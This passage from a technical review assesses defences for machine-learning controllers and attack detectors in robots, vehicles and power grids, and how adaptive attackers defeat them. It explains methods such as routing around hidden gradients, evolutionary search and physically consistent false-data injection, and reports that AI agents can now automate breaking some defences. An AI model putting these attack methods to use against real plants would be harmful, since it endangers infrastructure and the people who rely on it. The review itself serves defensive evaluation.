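| Level 1: three neighbouring laser rays show an obstacle | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2: one ray is enough | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3: as level 2, with a wider range for the other rays | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

An attack could make the standard network drive the robot forward when a large object was 10 cm away. The hardened networks were immune to this, but the level 1 network failed in a narrow hallway and when it had to go around boxes. Its errors were conditional, as both it and the level 2 network failed only while moving forward. Lechner and colleagues had shown mathematically that conditional errors tend to occur near the edges of the safety domains. The guarantee covers only scans that show the obstacle, so an attacker who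 removes the obstacle from the scan can still make the robot hit it.

For the gesture network, the researchers used ordinary adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method. They let each pixel's colour values change by 0, 1 or 2 steps on a 256-step scale. The resulting networks misread 2, 2 and 18 gestures in the seven scenarios, and their accuracy on unaltered images was 98.4%, 92.8% and 71.9%. The errors were spread across the scenarios, which the researchers take as a sign that they were transient.

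The 18 errors are weaker evidence of a trade-off than they seem, because the hardening that caused them did not make that network robust. It classified only 32.5% of attacked training images correctly, whereas always answering "idle" would have scored about 45%. The hardening probably failed because the researchers retrained only the network's last few layers, which may have left it too little freedom to adapt.

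#### Testing newer methods on 456 models

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether newer methods reduce the accuracy lost to adversarial training. They tried smoother activation functions, stronger limits on the size of the weights, and vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. Finally, they tested larger networks, because Bubeck and Sellke had proved in 2021 that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting them.

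In the first task, networks steered a simulated car from camera images after training on summer and winter roads. Each network drove 100 runs without attacks in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. The researchers counted how often it left the road. Most networks with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter runs. None of the networks trained against large attacks drove safely. Adversarial training, which teaches networks to tolerate small pixel changes, did particular harm in autumn, a season they had not seen in training.

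The second task repeated the lidar experiment with networks up to 16 times larger. The largest scored 85.2% with standard training and 78.7%, 78.5% and 53.9% at the three safety levels. The earlier robot tests suggested that a network needs more than 80% to work acceptably.

The third task was gesture recognition. The table shows selected results, averaged over five training runs. The researchers measured ordinary accuracy on newly collected images but accuracy under attack on images held back from the original set, so accuracy under attack can be higher than ordinary accuracy.

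| Network | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 24 million parameters | Standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Attacks of 4 steps | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Small, 22 million parameters | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large, 304 million parameters | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Attacks of 8 steps | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large | Attacks of 8 steps, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

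Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighs the benefits of the newer methods by an order of magnitude. The network in the last row is a clear exception, since hardening raised its accuracy under attack by 69 percentage points with no measurable loss of ordinary accuracy. But the best unhardened network was still 5 points more accurate on ordinary images, and the gain required both a large transformer and weight perturbation.

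### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are much larger than the driving networks in the 2022 study and start from extensive general training. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked them with adversarial patches, which are patterns placed in the camera's view to mislead the model.

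In simulated tasks with many stages, patches in the views of both cameras cut one model's success rate from 93.2% to 10.0%. After 50,000 steps of adversarial training on the visual part of the model, its success rate was 92.6% without an attack and 85.2% with the original patches. The 0.6-point drop without an attack is three more failures in 500 trials, which could easily be chance. However, new patches designed against the retrained model cut its success rate to 43.8%.

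On a physical robot arm, the same kind of training raised average success under printed patches from 20.3% to 48.5%. The study gives no result for the hardened arm without patches, so the training's effect on normal performance on real hardware is unknown.

Other hardening has had a large hidden drawback. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, attacked a robot arm with a coloured spotlight. As a defence, they trained its model on images with random changes in colour, brightness and sharpness. In simulation, this seemed to do almost no harm. On one group of tasks without an attack, the ordinary model succeeded 81.2% of the time and the hardened model 79.4%, a rate that the most effective spotlight attack hardly lowered.

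The hardened model had learned to ignore colour. On another set of simulated tasks, it did as well with black-and-white images as with colour ones, whereas the ordinary model's success rate fell from 89.4% to 10.0%. Ignoring colour was a disadvantage when the physical arm had to choose between a red ball and a blue one.

| Training | Success without attack | Success under spotlight |
|---|---|---|
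| Ordinary | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Random changes, including hue | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Random changes, with hue kept fixed | 95.0% | 88.8% |

The remedy was to leave hue unchanged during training, so that red objects stayed red. A second, larger model gained much less from this and reached only 51.3% without an attack, possibly because it was already poor at telling colours apart. The problem had not shown up in the simulated tasks because they rarely required the robot to distinguish objects by colour alone. A hardened plant controller could likewise pass its usual tests after learning to ignore a sensor that matters only in an emergency.

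*What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) builds this distinction into training by teaching a robot to act the same when only the camera angle changes and differently when the task changes. At familiar angles, the robot succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 71.0% for standard reinforcement learning. At an unfamiliar angle of 28 degrees, it succeeded 32.9% of the time, compared with 20.6%. The tests included no attacks, so they show only tolerance of ordinary variation.

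Together, these results overturn the 2021 conclusion for large pretrained models when they face the kind of attack they were trained against. They are weaker evidence about small networks trained on limited data, which are closer to what many plants could run. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) still lists lower ordinary accuracy among the drawbacks of adversarial training. It also lists robust overfitting, in which longer training makes a model less robust to attacks on new data.

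### Training time

Each step of PGD requires another pass through the network, so a ten-step search adds about ten passes to every training update. Zhang and colleagues, who devised TRADES, say this usually makes training more than ten times slower, but note that later methods remove almost all of the slowdown. Safety-domain training was slower still, taking 2,000 passes through the data in the 2022 lidar experiment, compared with 20 for standard training.

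Researchers have found several ways to reduce the extra training time. Watanabe and colleagues used random changes instead of searching for the worst ones, and training took no longer than usual. In the robot-patch study, Zhang and colleagues reused earlier hardening by taking the weight changes learned on two groups of tasks and adding them to a model for a third. On the tasks with many stages, this model succeeded 79.4% of the time under the original patches without any adversarial training on those tasks, compared with 85.2% for the model that had trained on them.

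For automated driving, *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) limited the adversary to dangerous situations that the car could survive and adjusted their difficulty as training progressed. The method reached the target crash rate in 59% of the training steps that ordinary adversarial training needed, and its final crash rate was 26% lower. This supports earlier evidence that a controller learns little from an overpowering adversary.

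### Delay while the system runs

Unlike adversarial training, checking and repairing readings takes time while the plant runs. In the position example, suppose a check meant to make a gain of 0.5 safe delays every reading by three steps. At that gain, the controller keeps correcting errors it has already removed. After a real disturbance of 1 m, the machine overshoots by 1.25 m, swings back to 1.5 m on the original side and then keeps swinging wider. With a gain of 0.2, it still settles, so a slow check can force the controller to use a lower gain and respond more slowly.

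Hatami and colleagues examine timing in a case study of ANCHOR-Grid, which protects a digital twin of a power grid. A digital twin is a computer model that follows the state of the real system, and operators use this one for monitoring and planning. ANCHOR-Grid compares incoming data with tiny fluctuations in the grid's frequency, which are unpredictable and very hard to forge.

The detector's accuracy was 99.9% when the network delay was below 5 milliseconds and 95% when it was 200 milliseconds. It detected 94% of replayed signals that were five seconds old and 98.5% of those two minutes old. It detected 96.5% of attacks with 5% added noise and 88% with 20% noise. Each check takes seconds, which is fast enough for a digital twin.

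### False alarms and excessive caution

ANCHOR-Grid caught 99.8% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% when attacks were sparse. When attacks were frequent, it caught 97.5% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. At one check per second, those rates would produce about 170 and 1,300 false alarms a day, respectively.

Even the lower false-alarm rate could be a problem if the system responded automatically. If one check in 1,000 involved an attack, about two-thirds of all alarms would be false. Responding to every alarm would be worthwhile only if stopping an attack prevented more than twice the loss caused by an unnecessary response. Hatami and colleagues conclude that detectors alone should not make decisions in safety-critical systems.

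Training can also make a controller too cautious even when no alarm is triggered. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compared two driving policies in ordinary recorded traffic after they were trained on dangerous situations by different methods, SAGE and CAT. The CAT policy drove 22% more slowly than the SAGE policy and completed 67% of its route on average, compared with 77% for SAGE. The slower driving brought no measurable gain in safety, as the CAT policy's collision rate was 18% and the SAGE policy's was 16%.

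### When the plant no longer matches the model

A physical check can become less reliable as equipment wears out. If the motor in the position example loses 20% of its effect, the machine moves only 1.6 m when the controller orders a correction of 2 m. The residual of 0.4 m exceeds the 0.3 m limit, so the check rejects an accurate reading. After a correction of 1 m, the residual is only 0.2 m and the reading passes. The false alarms therefore occur when the machine is far from its target, which is when accurate readings matter most.

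Engineers can update the model instead of raising the limit, but *Implementing Responsible AI* warns that retraining on new data without thorough tests can make a system unstable. An attacker could also falsify readings so gradually that the updated model treats the change as wear. Independent measurements, such as a manual inspection of the motor, make this attack harder.

### Nominal and attacked results compared

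The table compares results before and after hardening. The studies used different tasks, measures and attacks, so the sizes of the changes cannot be compared across rows. The gesture result is the best of many combinations.

| Study | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| *Controllers* | | |
| Chung and Zhang, voltage control, reward | −7.11 → −6.73 | −19.96 → −8.49 |
| van der Sar and colleagues, power grid, time survived | 87.3% → 57.9% | 4.7% → 5.7% |
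| Lechner and colleagues, lidar robot, level 1 | 7 of 7 scenarios → 5 of 7 | Can be made to drive at a visible obstacle → cannot |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulated robot, tasks with many stages | 93.2% → 92.6% | 10.0% → 85.2% |
| Watanabe and colleagues, robot arm, hue fixed | 78.8% → 95.0% | 21.3% → 88.8% |
| *Other models* | | |
| Lechner and colleagues, gesture recognition, ViT-Large | 85.9% → 88.9% | 20.8% → 89.7% |
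| An and colleagues, traffic and pollution forecasts, error | 0.154 → 0.155 | 0.325 → 0.197 |
| Huang and colleagues, heat equation, error | 1.2% → 2.3% | 54.0% → 2.7% |

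## Testing the defences against attackers who know them

A defence can score well under attack because it is strong or because the attack was weak. For image classifiers, the attack has often turned out to be weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. The new attacks were simpler than the old ones. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

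### When the test repeats the training

Chung and Zhang tested their hardened voltage controller only on attacks like those in its training, but a new attack can give a very different result. For example, the robot model that Zhang and colleagues hardened did only about half as well once they designed new patches against it.

Random disturbances are an even weaker test. Twenty pushes of size 1, each equally likely to go left or right, typically produce a net push of about 4.5. An adversary can push the same way every time and reach 20. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026), a simulated lander trained on random disturbances landed less precisely when a trained adversary chose the disturbances within the same limits.

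The remedy is to freeze the finished controller and train a new adversary against it, as Wu and colleagues did with RACER. If the adversary fails, it may have been poorly trained, so it is better to train several.

The adversary also needs the right objective. In the voltage study, one attack lowered the controller's estimate of future reward more than the other did, but it harmed the actual reward less. Tramèr and colleagues would call lowering the estimate an inconsistent objective, because a better search does not reliably produce a stronger attack. An attack on the actual reward over the whole day would have been a sounder test.

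Some tests use only attacks that the defence expects. The physical check in Sun and colleagues' platoon worked until the attacker knew the equations of motion. An attacker may not even need the equations. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who lacks them but keeps the observable signs of the attack within a set limit. The control loop then turns the small errors into a large physical deviation.

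Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added component stops the training attack from finding damaging inputs, the model trains on harmless ones. Anyone who adds a physics-aware component should therefore also test a model adversarially trained without it.

### Gradients that a defence hides

PGD uses the gradient to find which direction of change makes the damage worse. Suppose a defence rounds each reading to the nearest 0.2, and the attacker may change a reading of 0.27 by up to 0.05. The controller receives 0.2. A tiny change to the reading doesn't alter that value, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. But the attacker can raise the reading just past 0.3 without exceeding the limit, and the controller then receives 0.4.

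In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences from one conference relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The adversarial training of Madry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients.

Physical defences can hide gradients too. A projection that raises every speed below 40 km/h to exactly 40 gives the same output for 20 and 21, so its gradient there is zero. A check that reports only "alarm" or "no alarm" also provides no useful gradient for an attacker's search.

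One way round this is to run the defence normally but calculate the gradient as if the troublesome step passed changes straight through. In the rounding example, the search then raises the reading and soon reaches 0.3.

If a defence uses randomness, an attack that tests it needs to average over many runs. Suppose the damage rises with a reading at a slope of 1, but the defence's noise gives each estimate of that slope a typical error of 3. A single estimate has the wrong sign 37% of the time, compared with 7% for the average of 20 estimates. When An and colleagues averaged their attack over 20 random runs, LogiC-Diff's forecasting error was 0.238, compared with 0.197 under ordinary PGD, but it was still lower than that of the other defences they tested.

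An attacker can also attack without using gradients, by trying changes and keeping the most damaging ones. *MoCo-EA* (2026) rounded images in steps of 0.2 and found that an evolutionary search over altered images did far better than gradient attacks.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient attack has failed because the gradients are poor:

- A single-step attack does more damage than a repeated one.
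- An attacker who sees only the outputs does better than one with full knowledge.
- Random guessing finds damaging inputs that the gradient search missed.
- A much larger limit does not make the attack more successful.
- Some attacks fail even with no limit at all.

A defence can hide its gradients without showing these signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) therefore warn against treating the list as conclusive, especially for defences that add random noise.

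AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues had argued that nobody could, because each attack has to fit its defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built an agent that broke 13% of a collection of real defences on its own, and a stronger language model broke 21%. Those figures date from March 2025, and AI models have improved greatly since.

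### Test data that the model has almost seen

Detectors can also score well because their test data resemble their training data too closely. Readings taken half a second apart in a plant are often nearly identical. If researchers shuffle a recording before splitting it into training and test sets, many test readings will be near-copies of training readings.

*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of 18 earlier studies of data from industrial control systems, recommends training on earlier data and testing on later data, with no overlapping windows. It also recommends scaling the readings using only the training data.

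Scoring rules can inflate results as well. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) cites evidence against point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. Under this rule, a detector that flags 1% of readings at random has a 95% chance of being credited with detecting all of a 300-reading attack.

### A grid detector under increasingly strong attacks

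Hoque, Sharif and colleagues applied many of these precautions in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (November 2026). Their main detector is a random forest, which combines the votes of 300 decision trees. It uses 34 summary values for each half-second of grid operation, 22 from electrical measurements and 12 from network traffic. The data cover normal operation and five kinds of attack, including ransomware and false data injection.

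Dividing the data differently changed the result considerably. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal operation and each kind of attack.

| Division of the data | Score |
|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.96 |
| Divided into unbroken blocks of time | 0.93 |
| Trained on the past, tested on the next stretch, eight times | 0.88 |
| Trained on the first 75%, tested on the last 25% | 0.80 |

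Four other kinds of model also scored lower when they were trained on past data and tested on the period that followed than when the data was shuffled. A neural network that reads five successive windows had the highest score with shuffling, 0.99, and dropped the most without it, to 0.87. Shuffling raised the five models' scores by 0.05 to 0.12, while the four best models differed by only 0.03 without it.

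Even the lower scores may be too high. Each kind of attack came from a separate recording session, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the session. Its two most influential inputs were the number of packets and their total size, which could vary between sessions for reasons unrelated to the attack.

#### Four attackers

The attackers could change each input they controlled by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. The first three changed only the electrical inputs:

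- Random search tries many changes on the detector.
- The transfer attack runs PGD on a substitute neural network, because a random forest has no gradient, and applies the result to the forest.
- The adaptive attack queries the forest itself and adjusts the changes to its answers.
- The joint attack is adaptive and changes the network inputs as well.

| Attack | Score, undefended | Score, adversarially trained |
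|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Transfer | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adaptive | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Joint | 0.34 | 0.55 |

PGD did no better than random search, which is a sign of poor gradients. With only these results, the detector would have seemed to lose 0.16 under attack, but it lost 0.62 under the joint attack.

Hoque and colleagues also tried randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes a majority vote. Under the adaptive attack it scored 0.80, close to the 0.82 of adversarial training. The smoothed detector flagged 9.1% of normal windows, which is a false alarm about every five and a half seconds. They attribute these false alarms to smoothing. However, their breakdown by class shows that the undefended detector also mislabelled about 9% of normal windows in one test, so smoothing may have added few false alarms. They report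 no matching rate for adversarial training, so it is hard to compare the two defences on false alarms.

These attackers edit the detector's inputs directly. A real attacker could influence packet counts and average currents only indirectly, so the scores are stress-test results and don't predict how well the detector would work on a grid.

#### Attacks that obey the power-flow equations

Hoque and colleagues tested physically feasible attacks on a simulated grid with 14 buses. The attacker uses a linear power-flow model to recompute the readings from a false state, which leaves the usual residual unchanged. The detector uses the measurements themselves and can learn which states are unusual. The attacker then runs an evolutionary search for false states that the detector classifies as normal.

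The search cut the detector's score from 0.97 to 0.33. With equal numbers of normal and attacked cases, a detector that labels every case normal also scores 0.33.

In a version where some power lines had no meters, the detector's nominal score was 0.89, and under attack it caught 26% of the false data. Adversarial training on feasible attacks, including some found by the evolutionary search, raised the share caught to 53% but lowered the nominal score to 0.84.

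#### What the sensors could not show

Training can't help a detector if its inputs contain no trace of the attack. Hoque and colleagues tested this on real traffic in IEC-104, a protocol for controlling grid equipment. Using only message headers, their detector caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of replays. It caught only 11% of attacks that changed a reported value, because the false value is inside the message and the headers look the same.

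They then compared three sets of inputs on the simulated 14-bus grid, using simulated network data. The table shows the share of attacks caught with each set. False-alarm rates were about 6%.

| Inputs | Disrupted messages | Inconsistent false values | False values that obey the equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network data | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Physical residual | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

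The 6% and 7% results are no better than chance, because the detector flags normal data about as often. Attackers who knew only part of the grid were the easiest to catch, because their changes were large and inconsistent with each other. Testing only against such attackers will make a residual check look much better than it is.

Finally, the researchers used the full nonlinear power-flow equations. A false state moved one voltage angle by 4 degrees without triggering any alarm in the standard residual tests, so the researchers tried two other tests on the estimated state. The trend test is a cumulative sum test that predicts each value from the recent trend. Ordinary changes in demand move the angles and voltages together in a few typical ways, and the pattern test measures how far the state departs from them.

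The table shows the share of attacks each test caught when the false angle grew slowly, in 50 runs for each speed.

| Growth per step | Trend, 14 buses | Pattern, 14 buses | Trend, 118 buses | Pattern, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The trend test adapts to a slow drift, whereas the pattern test responds to the total error, however slowly it builds up. Each run on the larger grid lasted only 40 steps, so the slowest attacks may still have been too small for the pattern test to detect when the run ended. Hoque and colleagues have not measured how large an error must be for the test to detect it on that grid.

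The pattern test has not been tried against an attack designed to defeat it. A false value at a single bus is hard to hide, because on average 88% of the change, measured by squared size, falls outside the normal patterns. An attacker who changes the values at many buses together could stay much closer to those patterns, and the researchers leave that case to future work.

### Why a hardened part does not make a hardened system

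A self-driving car uses different models for keeping its lane, passing and parking. In *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) describe such a car as a state machine, a list of modes and the possible moves between them. The attacker wants to get the car into a chosen mode, such as "stopped", as soon as possible.

In each mode, the attacker has a probability α of forcing a chosen action. Otherwise the car behaves normally. The probability of moving to a given mode is therefore

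α × (1 if the forced action leads there, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (the normal probability of going there)

With these probabilities, the attacker's problem becomes a Markov decision process, and standard methods find the best attack for every mode.

Suppose the car is keeping its lane, and the attacker can try to trick it into either slowing down or starting to park. Each trick has a 50% chance of working. A further attack then has a 20% chance of stopping the car if it is slowing and a 60% chance if it is parking. If we ignore what the car might do by itself, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time through slowing and 30% of the time through parking, so the attacker chooses parking.

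Engineers now harden the parking sensors and cut the success rate of attacks on them from 60% to 10%. The attacker switches to slowing, which still works 10% of the time. Parking is now six times harder to attack, but the car as a whole is only three times harder to attack. The best attack on lane-keeping has also changed, although nobody altered the lane-keeping models.

An attack's success also depends on how the car reacts. A fake obstacle may stop a cautious car, but a car tuned to keep moving will drive around it, so the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes.

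The same reasoning applies to a defence with a fallback. In Ghiro and colleagues' platoon, an alarm makes the cars rely on radar while they widen the gaps between them. An attacker who can falsify the radar may want to send an obviously false message to trigger that alarm.

Choi and colleagues present a framework with illustrative cases and do not measure a defence. They assume that the attacker knows the whole state machine and that a failed attack has no effect. They leave open how to redesign the state machine to make such attacks harder.

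### How far results carry over to real plants

The evidence for these defences comes from three settings, each of which leaves something out.

| Setting | Examples | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Voltage control, vehicle platoons, the 14-bus and 118-bus grids | Ways in which the real plant differs from the simulator |
| Recorded data | Water-plant detectors, traffic forecasts, IEC-104 traffic | The effect of the model's output on what happens next |
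| Hardware | The lidar robot, robot arms | The scale, equipment and operators of a working plant |

In a simulation, the attack, the defence and the plant often share the same equations. Hoque and colleagues generated demand artificially and assumed that every meter was equally noisy. Noise varies between real meters, and real demand may follow more patterns than simulated demand, which could make the pattern test less sensitive.

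Recorded data contain real noise, but they don't show what would happen after a wrong decision. In a cruise-control simulation by Ben Othmane and colleagues, small, sustained errors in the speed reading first made the gap between the cars grow. The gap then shrank rapidly to almost zero, indicating a collision. A test that stopped early would have recorded only a wide, safe gap.

Research on industrial attack detection also relies heavily on recordings from three public datasets, SWaT, WADI and HAI, according to *Between Zeros and Ones* (2026). Each covers a particular test plant and set of attacks, so a good score may not carry over to another plant. Tests on recordings also usually leave out processing delays and gradual changes in the plant, according to *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*.

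Hardware results for hardened controllers come mainly from robots. For power grids, one project closer to real equipment is DerGuard, led by Saman Zonouz at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It covers solar panels, batteries and vehicle chargers, which attackers could use to overload a grid or disturb its voltage. Georgia Tech says DerGuard will combine device security, system-wide analysis and AI to find and fix weaknesses automatically.

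*Securing the Grid's Edge* (Smith, 2026) reports that a team at the University of Illinois tests simulated attacks on the kind of physical equipment that utilities use. The equipment exchanges data but carries no live power. Such tests can show whether an attacker could take over a device, but not how the grid would respond. The US Department of Energy is funding the $4.2 million project, which began in September 2024.

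The first phase was due to end in September 2026, with a possible 12-month extension. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), published that month, describes the laboratory's work but gives no trial results. DerGuard also looks for weaknesses in devices, so even good results would not directly show that adversarial training protects a controller. Zonouz's stated aim is a grid that keeps operating safely when an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it, and testing this requires measuring the grid as well as the model.

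### Five questions about a claimed gain

- Attack limit: How large could the false data be, at how many sensors and for how long? Did the test go beyond the attacks used in training?
- Attacker knowledge: Did the attacker know the finished defence and adapt to it?
- Physical feasibility: Could the false readings occur in the plant, and would they pass the checks it already has?
- Nominal score: How did the defence change ordinary performance and false alarms, and was the undefended system any good to begin with?
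- Closed-loop outcome: Did the plant stay safe while the controller acted on the false data, or did the researchers score only the model's output?
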